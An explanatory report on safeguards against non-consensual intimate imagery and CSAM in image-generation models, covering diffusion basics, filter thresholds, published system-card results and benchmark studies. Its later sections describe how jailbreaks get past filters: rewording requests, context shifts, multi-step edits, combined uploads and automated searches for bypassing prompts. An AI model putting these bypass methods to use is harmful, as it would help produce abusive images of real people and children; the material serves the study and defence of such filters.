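# Preventing harmful image generation: how fine-tuning, jailbreaks and integration get around content filters

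## What is an image-generation model, and where can safeguards be placed?

An image-generation model, or image model for short, is a large neural network that makes or edits pictures on request. Its developers train it on a vast collection of captioned images. A user can then type a description, or upload a photograph with an instruction, and get a new picture back. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, says its models produce more than 3 billion images a week, as The Next Web reported in September 2026.

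Some users ask for pictures that the law or the company's rules forbid, and two kinds matter most here. Non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) means sexual or nude images of a real person made or shared without that person's consent. Child sexual abuse material (CSAM) includes wholly or partly synthetic images where the law covers them. Developers can place safeguards against both at several points, from collecting training data to taking down published pictures. Whether a safeguard holds depends partly on how the model makes a picture, and even more on whose computer runs the model.

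### How noise becomes a picture

Most current image models work by removing noise. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) set out the design behind Stable Diffusion, a model that Stability AI released in 2022 for anyone to download.

Training starts from a finished picture. An encoder compresses it into a smaller grid of numbers, called a latent. With a compression factor of 8, one of several that Rombach and colleagues tried, a picture 512 pixels on a side shrinks to a 64-by-64 grid, and working on the small grid saves a great deal of computation. The training program then mixes random noise into the latent. In the notation of Zang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Instruction-based Image Editing*, a survey of the field, the mixture at step *t* is

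$$z_t = \sqrt{\alpha_t}\,z_0 + \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

Here $z_0$ is the clean latent and $\epsilon$ is the noise. The number $\alpha_t$ falls from nearly 1 towards 0 as *t* rises, so a late $z_t$ holds almost nothing but noise. The network receives $z_t$, the step number and the caption *c*, and has to predict the noise. Training adjusts the network's internal numbers, $\theta$, to shrink the average squared error

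$$\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, c)\|^2$$

To generate an image, the program works in the opposite direction, starting from pure noise and never looking up a stored picture. The network uses the caption to estimate how much of the input is noise, and the program removes part of that estimated noise. After many repetitions, a decoder turns the cleaned-up latent into pixels in a single pass.

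The request guides each of those steps. A text encoder converts it into a series of vectors, which are lists of numbers that represent its meaning. Through cross-attention, the model scores how relevant each vector is to each position in the latent grid, and gives each position a blend of the vectors weighted by those scores. This is how a request for "a red hat" makes the hat red and places it on a head. The text encoder converts a forbidden request in the same way as any other, so any refusal has to come from somewhere else.

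Newer "flow-matching" models predict a direction from noise towards a picture instead of predicting the noise itself. The difference matters little here. *OPSD-Erase* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) treats both families as one loop that starts from noise and repeatedly applies a learned update. Some other models build a picture piece by piece, much as a language model writes word by word, and Zang and colleagues also describe hybrids of the two approaches.

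A model trained this way can combine things that never appeared together in its training data. Kale, Portnoff and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, trained diffusion models on separate photographs of blond people and of people in glasses. The models produced images of blond people in glasses, even though the training data contained none. The experiment was a harmless stand-in for the worry that a model trained on ordinary pictures of children and on adult pornography could combine those too.

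### Editing a photograph

Editing takes a source image as well as written instructions. Zang and colleagues list edits ranging from removing an object or swapping a background to changing a person's pose. In recent editors, the new picture still begins as noise. *Rethinking Where to Edit* (2026) describes how the instruction and the source photograph stay fixed as guidance while the loop denoises the new picture. Another technique, inversion, runs the loop backwards to find a noisy starting point that would lead to the photograph, then denoises from there under a new request.

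One set of weights often handles both text-to-image generation and image editing. According to *VIBE* (2026), developers build many practical editors by adapting text-to-image models. The model in *Boogu-Image-0.1* (2026) switches to editing whenever the user supplies a reference image.

When a model accepts photographs as input, more people can become victims. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) traces this change in 2022. Early misuse of Stable Diffusion centered on celebrities. New tools could then learn a face from three to five pictures, or repaint part of an existing picture, so a few social media or yearbook photographs became enough to target almost anyone. Safeguards also have more to check when a model accepts photographs. *M-ErasureBench* (Weng, Liao and colleagues, 2025) tested models altered to forget everyday things such as airplanes. The alteration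 mostly worked against plain typed requests but largely failed when the starting point came from a picture of the thing.

### The weights and the system around them

The numbers a model learns during training are called its weights, and they are stored in a file. ChatGPT is a system built around such files, with an app, user accounts, and software that screens requests and finished pictures.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026), which reports the company's own safety tests, shows how much that surrounding software matters. OpenAI wrote prompts to elicit sexual images that break its rules. GPT-Image-2.5-Sunburst, one of the release's two models, answered 10.4% of them with a safe picture. Moderation blocked 89.1%, and the remaining 0.52% produced an unsafe picture that the system would have shown to the user. Some of the blocked requests might have produced harmless pictures,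 since part of the blocking happens before any picture exists. But someone who had only the model's weights would not have the moderation that blocked those requests.

A hosted model stays on its company's computers, and people use it through an app, a website or a programming interface. The company controls the weights, the filters and the accounts, and can change any of them for all users at once. Anyone can download, run and alter an open-weight model. Its developer decides what goes into the weights before release, but whoever runs a copy decides nearly everything afterwards. Black Forest Labs, which makes the FLUX image models, acknowledges in *Capable, Open, and Safe* (2026) that if a vulnerability is found after release, nobody can fully withdraw all the copies. A company can release models both ways. VentureBeat reported that Black Forest Labs kept two versions of FLUX.2 as hosted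 services and offered another as a download.

OpenAI launched DALL-E 2 in April 2022 as a hosted model. The company filtered the training data, screened requests and pictures, and suspended suspicious accounts. Stability AI released Stable Diffusion that August with open weights and a content filter that users could easily switch off. Researchers later got some sexual images out of DALL-E 2, but Kamachee and colleagues know of no evidence that anyone used it to make non-consensual intimate images of individuals at scale. Altered versions of Stable Diffusion became effective tools for doing this. The comparison does not isolate the effect of hosting, because Stable Diffusion's training data also contained a good deal of pornography and some child sexual abuse material.

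A company that hosts its own model controls every safeguard, but it can still set them badly. In late December 2025, users began using the editing feature of Grok, a model hosted by Elon Musk's company xAI, to make non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII). Kamachee and colleagues cite a count of 7,751 sexualized images an hour at the peak.

Open-weight models also involve more parties. Kamachee and colleagues describe a supply chain in which developers publish weights on distribution platforms, other people download and modify them and upload the results, and app makers build the modified models into products that people can use without technical skill. The original developer and the large platforms are the bottlenecks in this chain because there are far fewer of them than modifiers and users.

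### Why NCII and CSAM are the test cases

Both harm a growing number of real people. Kale and colleagues cite a survey by Thorn, a child-safety nonprofit, in which 1 in 17 American teenagers said they had been a victim of deepfake nudes. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a nonprofit that assesses reports of child sexual abuse imagery and works to get it removed, judged 8,029 AI-generated images and videos from 2025 to show realistic abuse, according to its *AI CSAM Report 2026* (2026). *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) reports that, counting images alone, the IWF found 6,310 in the first half of 2026, up from 4,512 in all of 2025. These figures cover only what the IWF came across, so the true totals are presumably higher.

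Safeguards against CSAM are hard to verify. The output is illegal in most countries, so even rare failures matter. But developers generally cannot test for these failures directly, because deliberately generating CSAM is a crime in the United States, even for a safety test. Kale and colleagues report that developers either test stand-in concepts or avoid such testing altogether.

An image made with its subject's consent can look identical to non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), so testers have to rely on visible features. In testing for Black Forest Labs, human reviewers marked images as potential NCII based on factors such as whether they showed a person undressed and whether that person was still identifiable. These criteria are workable, but they treat every identifiable nude as suspect, even when the subject consented.

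### One request, from training data to takedown

Suppose someone uploads a photograph of a coworker to a hosted service and asks for a nude version.

The first safeguard was applied much earlier, to the **training data**. Black Forest Labs filters out pornographic material and, with the IWF's help, known CSAM. Lawful pornography also has to be removed because the model can combine concepts it learned from different images. A model trained on few images of nude bodies should be worse at inventing a nude body for the coworker.

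Developers can also build a safeguard into the model's **weights** by training the finished model further so that it no longer produces a chosen kind of content. Researchers call this concept erasure. Black Forest Labs ran several rounds of such training, aimed at both typed requests and uploaded photographs. When it works, the model might ignore the instruction or crop the figure, even with no filter running.

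On the service itself, the first safeguard is **request screening**. OpenAI uses a language model to check the request against its policies before anything reaches the image model. A second checker then examines the text and the photograph together, which matters here because the photograph of a clothed coworker is harmless on its own.

If the request gets through, a safeguard can act on the **generation process**. Some methods add a term to the denoising loop that steers each step away from unsafe content, without changing the model's weights. **Output screening** happens after generation. OpenAI's checker examines the finished picture and can withhold it.

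**Account monitoring** is meant to catch users who repeatedly make blocked requests. One blocked request might be a misunderstanding, but a long run of them from the same account looks like intent. Black Forest Labs says it may ban users who break its rules. To detect CSAM, OpenAI checks files against hashes (digital fingerprints) of known abuse images and runs a classifier over uploads to find new ones. Its staff report what they find.

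The last safeguard is **removal after publication**. Platforms can use hashes to recognize copies of a known image, and the IWF added 317,101 images and videos to its hash list in 2025, according to its *Annual Report 2025*. OpenAI attaches origin data and an invisible watermark to its pictures, which can help investigators trace them. These measures come late for the coworker, since others may already have seen and saved the picture.

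When someone makes the same request of a downloaded model running at home, safeguards in the training data and weights still apply. Screening works only if that person leaves it on, and there is no account for a company to monitor. Black Forest Labs' license for its most capable open models requires filters, but Kamachee and colleagues consider usage terms for open weights effectively unenforceable. Removal still applies if the picture surfaces.

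### Moderation and prevention overlap

These safeguards are commonly sorted into two groups. Post-hoc moderation consists of content filters and removal procedures that a company adds to a finished model without changing what the model can generate. Preventive controls aim to stop a prohibited image from being made, by acting on the training data, the weights or the running service.

A request filter belongs to both groups, because engineers add it after training and it stops the picture before it is generated. An output filter is even harder to classify, because the company's computers have already generated the forbidden picture, though no user has seen it.

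A safeguard's place in the chain also doesn't determine how well it works. Alibaba reported filtering all the training data of Wan 2.1, an open-weight video model, for sexual content, which is about as early as prevention can start. Yet in the adult Reddit communities that Kamachee and colleagues examined, Wan 2.x models accounted for 40% of the search hits for ten popular video models, more than twice their share in general communities. Search hits are a rough measure, and adult content is a wider category than NCII, but the filtering was evidently not a major obstacle. By contrast, OpenAI's moderation, which was added around a finished model, let through about one in 200 of the sexual prompts in the company's own test.

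### Three routes around the chain

Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on a small set of examples, which can restore what data filtering and concept erasure removed. If the model is a downloaded copy, it also lacks the request screening, output screening and account monitoring of a hosted service. A jailbreak is a request written to get past the safeguards. It leaves the weights and account records intact but defeats the request screening, and often has to defeat the output screening too. In downstream integration, another company builds the model into its own product, which may not include the original developer's screening and account monitoring. That company also takes on part of the responsibility. OpenAI's *CSAM guidance* requires developers who build on its services to ensure that their own users comply with the law.

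## How do content filters work, and what do they miss in ordinary use?

Content filters are programs outside the model's weights that check a request or a finished picture and decide whether to block it. Even when nobody is trying to trick them, they let some prohibited pictures through and block some lawful ones.

### Checking the request

The simplest request filter is a word list that software checks each request against, blocking any request that contains a listed term. Thorn's *Trust and Safety Resources* (2020) offers companies more than 37,000 keywords associated with CSAM, in multiple languages, for screening messages, searches and requests to generative models. Word lists are fast and easy to inspect, but they ignore context. A list that contains "naked" blocks a request for a naked mole rat, and a harmful request passes if it uses only everyday words that aren't on the list.

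A text classifier is a smaller model trained on labeled examples. It reads the whole request and scores it for each category of forbidden content. The free moderation model described in OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) works this way and also accepts images. A good classifier can tell a request for the mole rat from one for the coworker if its training examples covered similar cases.

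Some companies now use a language model to assess whether a request breaks a written policy. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends this approach where a harm is new or nuanced, or where developers have too few examples to train a good classifier, but it is slower than using a classifier. In April 2026, the first checkpoint in OpenAI's own image service used text classifiers, and by September it used language-model policy checks.

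A request filter runs before the image is generated, so it can only predict what the image will show. The prompt "a woman at the beach" might produce a woman in a swimsuit or a nude woman, depending on the model and the random noise it starts from, which is one reason to check the finished image too.

### Checking the finished picture

Many output filters are image classifiers, which work like text classifiers but take pixels as input. ShieldGemma 2, a moderation model from Google, scores each image for violence, sexually explicit content and dangerous content. OpenAI's checker is a larger model trained to reason about the company's policies.

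Another kind of output filter compares the picture with stored concepts, using a network such as CLIP, which learned to match pictures with captions. CLIP converts a picture into a vector, and pictures with similar subjects get similar vectors. Engineers can therefore compute vectors for forbidden concepts in advance and block any picture whose vector is too close to one of them.

The filter that came with Stable Diffusion in 2022 worked this way. Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022), in *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*, took it apart to find out what it did. It converted each finished picture into a CLIP vector $v$ and compared that with 17 stored concept vectors $c_i$, using cosine similarity, a measure of how closely two vectors point in the same direction:

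$$\text{sim}(v, c_i) = \frac{v \cdot c_i}{\|v\|\,\|c_i\|}$$

Each concept had its own threshold. If the similarity exceeded any of them, the user got a black image instead of the picture.

The researchers had to reverse-engineer the filter because its makers had released the vectors without the words they represented. They found that it targeted sexual content and ignored violence and gore. A company building a product on Stable Diffusion could not have learned this from the documentation. In the *Model Card for stable-diffusion-safety-checker*, published by CompVis, the research group that shared the filter, many entries read "More information needed", including the entry for the filter's developer.

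Stable Diffusion finishes its picture before the filter runs, so someone with a downloaded copy can leave out the filter, however well it is documented. Zheng and colleagues assume that an attacker with an open-weight model can also remove request filters and any software that steers the denoising loop from outside the weights. A filter's accuracy matters much more on a hosted service, where users can't remove it.

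### Choosing a threshold

A classifier produces a score, and someone has to choose the cutoff for blocking. Researchers often use 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. *SafeVision* (2025), which compares image filters, applies that cutoff to a nudity detector, and *Going PLACES* (2026), a study of image safety in the Global South, applies it to ShieldGemma 2. The 0.5 cutoff is a convention, and a company can choose another number.

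Suppose a classifier gives a dimly lit nude a score of 0.45 and a swimwear advertisement 0.48. A threshold of 0.5 lets both through, 0.46 blocks only the advertisement, and 0.4 blocks both. No threshold blocks only the nude, because the classifier scored it lower than the advertisement. Across many pictures, lowering the threshold blocks more prohibited content but also more lawful content.

Three measures describe a filter's performance. Recall is the share of prohibited items the filter catches. The false-positive rate is the share of lawful items it blocks. Precision is the share of blocked items that were prohibited.

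Filters can also harm users by wrongly blocking images. In *Nano Banana Pro*, a thread on Google's developer forum named after the company's image model, a user complained that the model's filter was blocking entire categories of clothing and forcing small businesses back into expensive photo shoots. In another thread, *Possible regression in IMAGE_SAFETY filtering for Nano Banana Pro*, users described trouble with sleepwear and with a virtual fitting room. These complaints can't show how often the filter errs, but they involve lawful pictures that look a bit like forbidden ones, where one would expect errors.

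### A million requests

Suppose a service receives a million requests, 1% of which are prohibited. If its filter misses 5% of the prohibited requests and wrongly blocks 1% of the lawful ones, it would let through 500 prohibited requests and block 9,900 lawful ones.

| | Prohibited | Lawful | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 9,500 | 9,900 | 19,400 |
| Allowed | 500 | 980,100 | 980,600 |
| Total | 10,000 | 990,000 | 1,000,000 |

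The filter lets 500 prohibited requests through, and 51% of its blocks fall on people who asked for something lawful. This happens because lawful requests outnumber prohibited ones by 99 to 1, so a small error rate among them produces as many blocks as a high catch rate among the rest. In general, if $p$ is the prohibited share of requests, $r$ is recall and $f$ is the false-positive rate, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{p\,r}{p\,r + (1-p)\,f}$$

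Precision therefore depends on what users request as well as on the filter. If only 0.1% of requests were prohibited, the same filter would correctly block 950 requests and wrongly block 9,990, so about 91% of its blocks would be mistakes.

Suppose the company lowers the threshold, so that the filter misses only 2% of prohibited requests but blocks 3% of lawful ones. In the original example, 200 prohibited requests would get through instead of 500, but the number of lawful requests blocked would rise from 9,900 to 29,700. The company would turn away 66 more lawful requests for each additional prohibited one it stopped. That might be a good trade if the prohibited pictures are CSAM, and a poor one if they are merely in bad taste, so it makes sense to set thresholds separately for each kind of content.

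These numbers are invented, but they are small compared with real use. People create 4 billion images a week with OpenAI's tools, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026). At that volume, one failure per million images would mean 4,000 failures a week.

### What pixels cannot show

Some errors have nothing to do with thresholds, because the picture does not contain the answer.

Consent is the clearest example of what filters miss, because an image made with consent can look identical to non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII). The request sometimes contains a clue, such as a mention of a coworker, but users don't have to say who is in a photograph. Blocking all realistic nudity removes the need to judge consent, but a service that allows adult content can't do this.

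Filters also have difficulty telling whether a face belongs to a real private person. A filter can learn to recognize a film star from thousands of labeled photographs, but to recognize anybody's coworker it would need a database of nearly everyone's face, which would itself be a serious privacy problem. An uploaded photograph strongly suggests that a real person is involved, but it might show the user or someone generated by another image model. A typed request may give no hint at all, and an invented face can resemble a real person by accident.

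A filter can usually distinguish a small child from a middle-aged adult, but a 17-year-old and a 19-year-old can look alike, and the legal cutoff is commonly 18. A picture doesn't show a real person's date of birth, and an invented person doesn't have one, so the filter can only estimate how old the figure looks. A cautious company could block sexual images of anyone who looks younger than, say, 25. That would catch more images of teenagers but also block many of adults.

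### Known images and new ones

Companies can detect illegal images that investigators have already found without guessing anyone's age, by matching files against a list of hashes, the digital fingerprints introduced earlier. An ordinary cryptographic hash changes completely if one pixel changes, so platforms use perceptual hashes, which stay similar when someone resizes or compresses a picture. Hive's *CSAM Detection*, the documentation for a commercial tool, describes software that hashes an uploaded file, searches an index of known CSAM and returns each match with a distance, which is small when the two files are nearly the same.

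Hash matching compares an image with a list of known abuse images, so it can't recognize a new one. Image models start from fresh random noise and produce a new picture nearly every time. Hash matching can still stop a user from uploading a known abuse image for editing, and it can catch copies of a generated image, but only after somebody finds that image and adds it to the list.

Detecting previously unseen CSAM falls to classifiers. Tech Policy Press' *Why AI Model Cards Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* counts fewer than five that are commercially available, with little published about how well they work. In November 2026 OpenAI released another, free to vetted organizations, and published test results with it. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, which receives American reports of such material, helped OpenAI train and test the classifier on images from past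 cases.

OpenAI estimated that the new classifier would flag 48% fewer user uploads than its existing tool while finding about as many abusive images, so precision would roughly double, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026). Raising a classifier's threshold also reduces false alarms, but it normally misses more abusive images. A better classifier can reduce both kinds of error.

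Two outside companies also reported results for the classifier. At fal, reviewers confirmed that 72% of its high-confidence flags were new CSAM. SafetyKit found that the classifier detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations that sexualize children. The first figure is precision and the second is recall, so neither result confirms the other. The 72% also depends on how much abusive material fal's users upload.

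The average detection rates conceal a large racial gap. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, point out that the main detection signal missed about 38.7% of the abusive images tagged as showing Black people, compared with 9.7% to 15.5% for the other racial groups reported. If the test images resemble those in circulation, abuse of Black children is at least twice as likely to go undetected. Rodriguez and colleagues credit OpenAI with making the gap visible. Other developers do not publish such figures, so outsiders cannot tell whether their classifiers do better.

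### How classifiers do in tests

Researchers can test filters for adult and violent content more openly, and the results vary widely. *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (2026) compared three filters with human labels on 400 generated images. Two people labeled the images as safe or unsafe and settled disagreements by discussion. OpenAI's moderation service agreed with the human labels on 89.2% of the images, a research classifier called Unsafe Diffusion on 73.5%, and the old Stable Diffusion filter on 59.0%. The Stable Diffusion filter's narrow focus on sexual content may explain part of its low score. Missed images and wrongly blocked ones both count as disagreements, so the figures don't show which mistake each filter tends to make.

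In *Going PLACES*, participants made images and marked the ones they considered harmful. The ShieldGemma 2 filter rated 55.5% of these as safe. Some of the disagreement is unsurprising, because participants could object to things outside the filter's three categories. But the filter had the most trouble detecting sexually explicit images, which are one of those categories. Perhaps the participants' standard for "explicit" differed from the filter's.

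Filters also disagree with each other, and two that block similar amounts of content can still block largely different things. *Whose View of Safety?*, a 2025 study of how people from different backgrounds judge generated images, compares human raters applying a policy with two classifiers, ShieldGemma and LlavaGuard, on the same pairs of requests and images. The three rated 24%, 25% and 34% of the pairs unsafe, but all three agreed on that rating for only 9% of the pairs.

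The choice of test images can make a filter look much better than it will be in use. *KidsNanny* (2026), which presents a filter meant to protect children, tests models on 11,685 safe pictures that contain no people. Every model let about 99% of them through, but pictures such as landscapes are easy cases, and the researchers treat this result as uninformative. Their main test uses 1,054 images, 683 of them sexual and unsafe. If the imaginary filter from the million-request example were run on a set like that, more than 99% of the images it blocked would be unsafe, compared with 49% in the example, purely because unsafe images are so common in the test.

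*FVH-Bench* (2026) uses a harder comparison, with 500 harmful images and 200 harmless ones that take the same visual forms. But 200 is a small sample for measuring rare errors. A filter that wrongly blocks 1% of such harmless images would make two errors on average, and about 13% of the time it would make none.

### What OpenAI has published about its image service

A hosted service combines several filters, so the result for the whole system matters more than the score of any one classifier. OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0, published in April, describes a test in which the company generated 3,112 images from requests designed to produce all kinds of forbidden content, including violence and sex. An automated grader judged that 685 of the images broke the rules, and OpenAI then checked which filters would have caught them.

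| | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Images generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Images that broke the rules | 685 | 464 |
| Caught by the image filter | 87.3% | 76.9% |
| Caught by the request filter | 77.2% | 47.8% |
| Caught by at least one | 96.1% | 87.5% |
| Missed by both | 27 images (3.9%) | 58 images (12.5%) |

In standard mode, the 27 images that the filters missed are 3.9% of those that broke the rules and 0.9% of all those generated. OpenAI can therefore correctly report that 99.1% of the results were safe, but that figure includes more than 2,400 images that were harmless before any filtering. The 3.9% is a better measure of how well the filters work.

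Using two filters clearly helped, though slightly less than it would have if their mistakes were unrelated. The request filter caught 69% of the 87 images that the image filter missed, compared with its usual 77%, so about 27 images got past both filters instead of the expected 20. Images that are hard for one filter seem to be a little harder for the other.

Thinking mode lets the model reason before it draws, and OpenAI trained the model to use this step to turn forbidden requests into acceptable pictures. In this mode, 6.7% of images broke the rules, compared with 22.0% without it. The filters missed a much larger share of the rule-breaking images made in thinking mode, possibly because the model had already avoided the obvious cases. Overall, the two modes were almost equally safe, with 99.2% of results safe in thinking mode.

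The September card for Images 2.5 reports a bypass rate, the share of adversarial requests that end with the user seeing an unsafe image. Across all categories, the rate was 1.09% for Sunburst and 1.41% for Flare, the two models in the release, and 1.64% for the older Images 2.0. In April, Images 2.0 had scored about 0.9% in standard mode. The tests presumably differed, so comparing figures across cards would be a mistake.

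For sexual requests, the failure rate was 0.52% for Sunburst, 1.04% for Flare and 2.07% for the old model, Images 2.0. These percentages are exactly what 193 requests would give if one, two and four had failed, so the apparent fourfold improvement from Images 2.0 to Sunburst may reflect only three fewer failures. With one failure in 193, Sunburst's true rate could plausibly be close to 3%. OpenAI notes that none of the differences in the rate of unsafe pictures shown was statistically significant. The card also has no separate line for NCII or for sexual images of minors, the two kinds of content where a miss does the most harm. OpenAI mentions additional tests concerning minors but gives no results.

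Neither card reports how often the filters block lawful requests, and the tests could not have measured this because every request sought forbidden content. Between Images 2.0 and Sunburst, the share of sexual requests blocked rose from 87.6% to 89.1%, and the share of unsafe pictures fell by about the same amount. A more accurate filter would produce this pattern, but so would the old filter with a lower threshold, which would also block more lawful requests, such as those for pictures of swimwear.

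## Why do jailbreaks get past content filters?

Filters make mistakes even when users mean no harm, and people who want a forbidden picture can look for those mistakes by rewording a refused request, uploading a different photograph or splitting the job into smaller edits. Jailbreaks matter mostly on hosted services, because users don't need one when a tool has no filter. The watchdog AI Forensics found that seven of nine top image tools on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, would undress a woman in response to a plain request (Stan, 2026, *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds*).

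### The filter and the image model are different programs

A request filter has to predict what the image model will draw, but the two are usually trained on different data and for different purposes. The image model is trained on a vast number of captions, so it can follow indirect descriptions, slang and often several languages. The filter is trained to sort requests into a few categories. A jailbreak works when the image model responds to a meaning that the filter doesn't detect.

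Let $f(x)$ be the filter's score for a request $x$, let $\tau$ be the threshold for blocking, and let $g(x)$ be the chance that the image model turns the request into a forbidden picture. The dangerous requests are those for which

$$f(x) < \tau \quad \text{and} \quad g(x) \text{ is high}$$

To eliminate jailbreaks without blocking nearly everything, the filter would have to interpret requests about as well as the image model does. A filter can therefore become less effective even if nobody changes it. If a company upgrades the image model so that it can interpret more requests, $g(x)$ rises for some of them while $f(x)$ stays the same.

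Keyword filters are the weakest kind of content filter, and rewording a request can get past them. *T2I-RiskyPrompt* (2025), a benchmark of risky requests, tested a keyword filter in front of an early version of Stable Diffusion. Only 2% of the plainly worded requests produced a risky picture, but five published ways of rewording them raised the figure to between 10% and 64%. These numbers don't describe a current service, because the image model is old and the filter is weak.

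Rewording a prompt is less effective against an output filter, because the filter checks the image itself. To get past both filters, a request must pass the prompt filter and produce an image that the output filter wrongly allows.

### Filters meet things they were not trained on

Output filters also miss some harmful images. *Red-Teaming NSFW Image Classifiers as Text-to-Image Safeguards* describes "context shifts", changes to the harmless parts of a scene that cause a classifier to miss the nudity in it. A classifier learns whatever patterns separate its training examples, so if most of the nude pictures had similar settings, it may rely partly on the setting and do worse when the setting changes.

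Every classifier misses some prohibited requests, and the problem becomes much more serious when people deliberately search for those requests. A filter's measured recall is an average over the requests in a test. Someone who keeps only the requests that worked soon has a collection that the filter misses entirely. A filter that catches 99% of prohibited requests in a test could catch almost none of these.

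### Uploaded pictures carry part of the meaning

When a user uploads a photograph, the written instruction alone may not show whether the request is harmful, because words like "it" or "this" can refer to something in the picture, which a text filter doesn't process.

In *Text-Aware, Vision-Blind*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured how much editing services' responses depend on the image and how much on the instruction. They paired 660 images, half safe and half unsafe, with the same nine instructions, making 5,940 combinations. The images came from 11 categories, such as violence, hate and sexual content. Three instructions were neutral, such as improving the picture's quality, three asked for something sensitive to be hidden, and three asked for something harmful. Because every image had the same instructions, any difference in the responses to safe and unsafe images had to come from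 the images.

The researchers tested the combinations on two older hosted models, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image and OpenAI's GPT-Image-1-mini, and on two versions of Alibaba's Qwen image editor, one hosted and one downloaded. The table shows the share of requests each hosted system allowed.

| Uploaded image | Instruction | Gemini | GPT | Hosted Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Neutral | 89.4% | 93.2% | 98.5% |
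| Unsafe | Neutral | 75.8% | 77.6% | 88.0% |
| Safe | Harmful | 13.1% | 18.5% | 97.9% |
| Unsafe | Harmful | 12.7% | 18.3% | 87.7% |

For Gemini and GPT, the instruction mattered far more than the picture. When the instruction was harmful, an unsafe picture changed the result by less than half a percentage point. Both systems also refused about a fifth of the requests to hide something in an unsafe picture, though a sensible filter would allow them.

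Alibaba's filter on the hosted version of Qwen seems to look mostly at the image. In tests by Yang and colleagues, the share of requests it allowed barely changed with the instruction but fell by about 10 points when the picture was unsafe. They conclude that the hosted version has a basic text filter, which doesn't seem to fit these results. The downloaded version allowed everything, so the hosted version's few blocks came from software around the model.

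Particular words still seem to matter a great deal. OpenAI's public moderation tool gave two of the harmful instructions identical scores, yet GPT refused one every time and allowed the other in 33% of cases. The researchers suspect that a single word triggered the refusals, but this is a guess, because they could see only the system's decisions and not how it made them.

The benchmark records whether a system returned a picture, not whether the picture was harmful. An allowed request to brighten a violent photograph, for example, isn't necessarily a failure, because the edit may be reasonable. The systems were also much more sensitive to sexual pictures than to other kinds. Gemini allowed 24.4% of requests with an unsafe sexual image, compared with 65.2% of those with a safe image in the same category. But this sensitivity does little to protect the coworker in the earlier example, because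 the uploaded photograph is innocent.

### Harmless steps can add up

A user can turn an ordinary picture into a forbidden one through a long series of edits, none of which looks harmful by itself. A filter that checks each instruction separately can miss this because each change is small. It can also miss a harmful combination of uploaded pictures, because each may be harmless until the model puts them together.

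Lee, Cho and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark, *UniSAFE*, to compare these situations. They wrote 781 descriptions of harmful pictures and turned each into four tasks: a typed request, an edit of one image, a combination of images, and a series of edits. The intended picture was the same in all four, so differences in the results should reflect how the request reached the model. The full benchmark, which also includes tasks that ask for harmful text, has 6,802 cases.

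Three AI models judged the results, and the bypass rate is the average of their verdicts. On a sample of responses, their severity ratings correlated closely with those of three human reviewers (r = 0.962). The table shows four of the 15 models tested.

| Model | Typed request | One edit | Combined images | Series of edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 26.4% | 29.0% | 34.8% | 31.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 44.0% | 51.6% | 43.5% | 53.9% |
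| Qwen-Image | 73.1% | 57.4% | Not tested | 53.9% |
| OmniGen2 | 55.8% | 44.9% | 26.1% | 17.4% |

In the two commercial systems, a series of edits bypassed the filters more often than a single typed request did, by 5 percentage points for GPT-5 and 10 for Gemini 2.5. Combining images also raised the bypass rate for GPT-5 but made no real difference for Gemini. These increases are fairly modest, and much of the weakness was already present with a single typed request.

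By contrast, all eight open-weight models that could handle a series of edits had a lower bypass rate on that task than on typed requests, probably because they were worse at it. A model that loses track of the picture after the third edit won't produce the harmful result, but it won't reliably produce a harmless one either. Lee and colleagues warn that the bypass rate can't distinguish safe behavior from a failure to follow instructions, and they expect these risks to grow as models get better at combining information. An open-weight model's low bypass rate on this task might therefore rise with its next upgrade.

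The commercial results show that output filters don't always stop a series of edits that ends in a forbidden picture, although in principle they should, since the picture is forbidden regardless of how the user got there. This finding applies to the benchmark's seven categories of harm. The benchmark counts moderate violations as well as severe ones, so its figures are not estimates for non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) or CSAM.

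### Where the 3% to 13% figures come from

Press reports have put bypass rates for leading image models between just under 3% and 13%. The source is probably a study by Kharlapenko, Bratchikov and colleagues (2026), in *RISE*, although its lowest headline figure is 3.3%. The researchers used software to search for requests that would make hosted models produce female nudity, which all the tested services prohibit.

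The software first used 2,500 image generations per model to explore different approaches, then another 1,500 on the five that had worked best. Each request produced up to three images and counted as a success if at least one was explicit.

| Model | Human-confirmed successes while exploring | Human-confirmed successes with the best approaches | AI judge's figure for the best approaches |
|---|---|---|---|
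| DALL-E 3 | 5.2% | 13.3% | 24.4% |
| Nano Banana 2 | 5.7% | 9.5% | 15.8% |
| GPT-Image-2 | 1.5% | 3.3% | 5.1% |

The headline figures therefore come from a persistent automated search that had already found what worked. They are rates per request, and the rate per image would be lower. With three images per request, the second stage covered only about 500 requests per model, so the 3.3% rate for GPT-Image-2 represents roughly 16 successes. DALL-E 3 dates from 2023 and is no longer a leading model.

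Nudity was also one of the better-defended categories. For GPT-Image-2, the estimated bypass rates were 19.1% for graphic violence and 31.0% for hateful images. The researchers adjusted these estimates for the AI judge's error rate instead of having people check every successful bypass. Human reviewers also agreed less about these two categories than about nudity.

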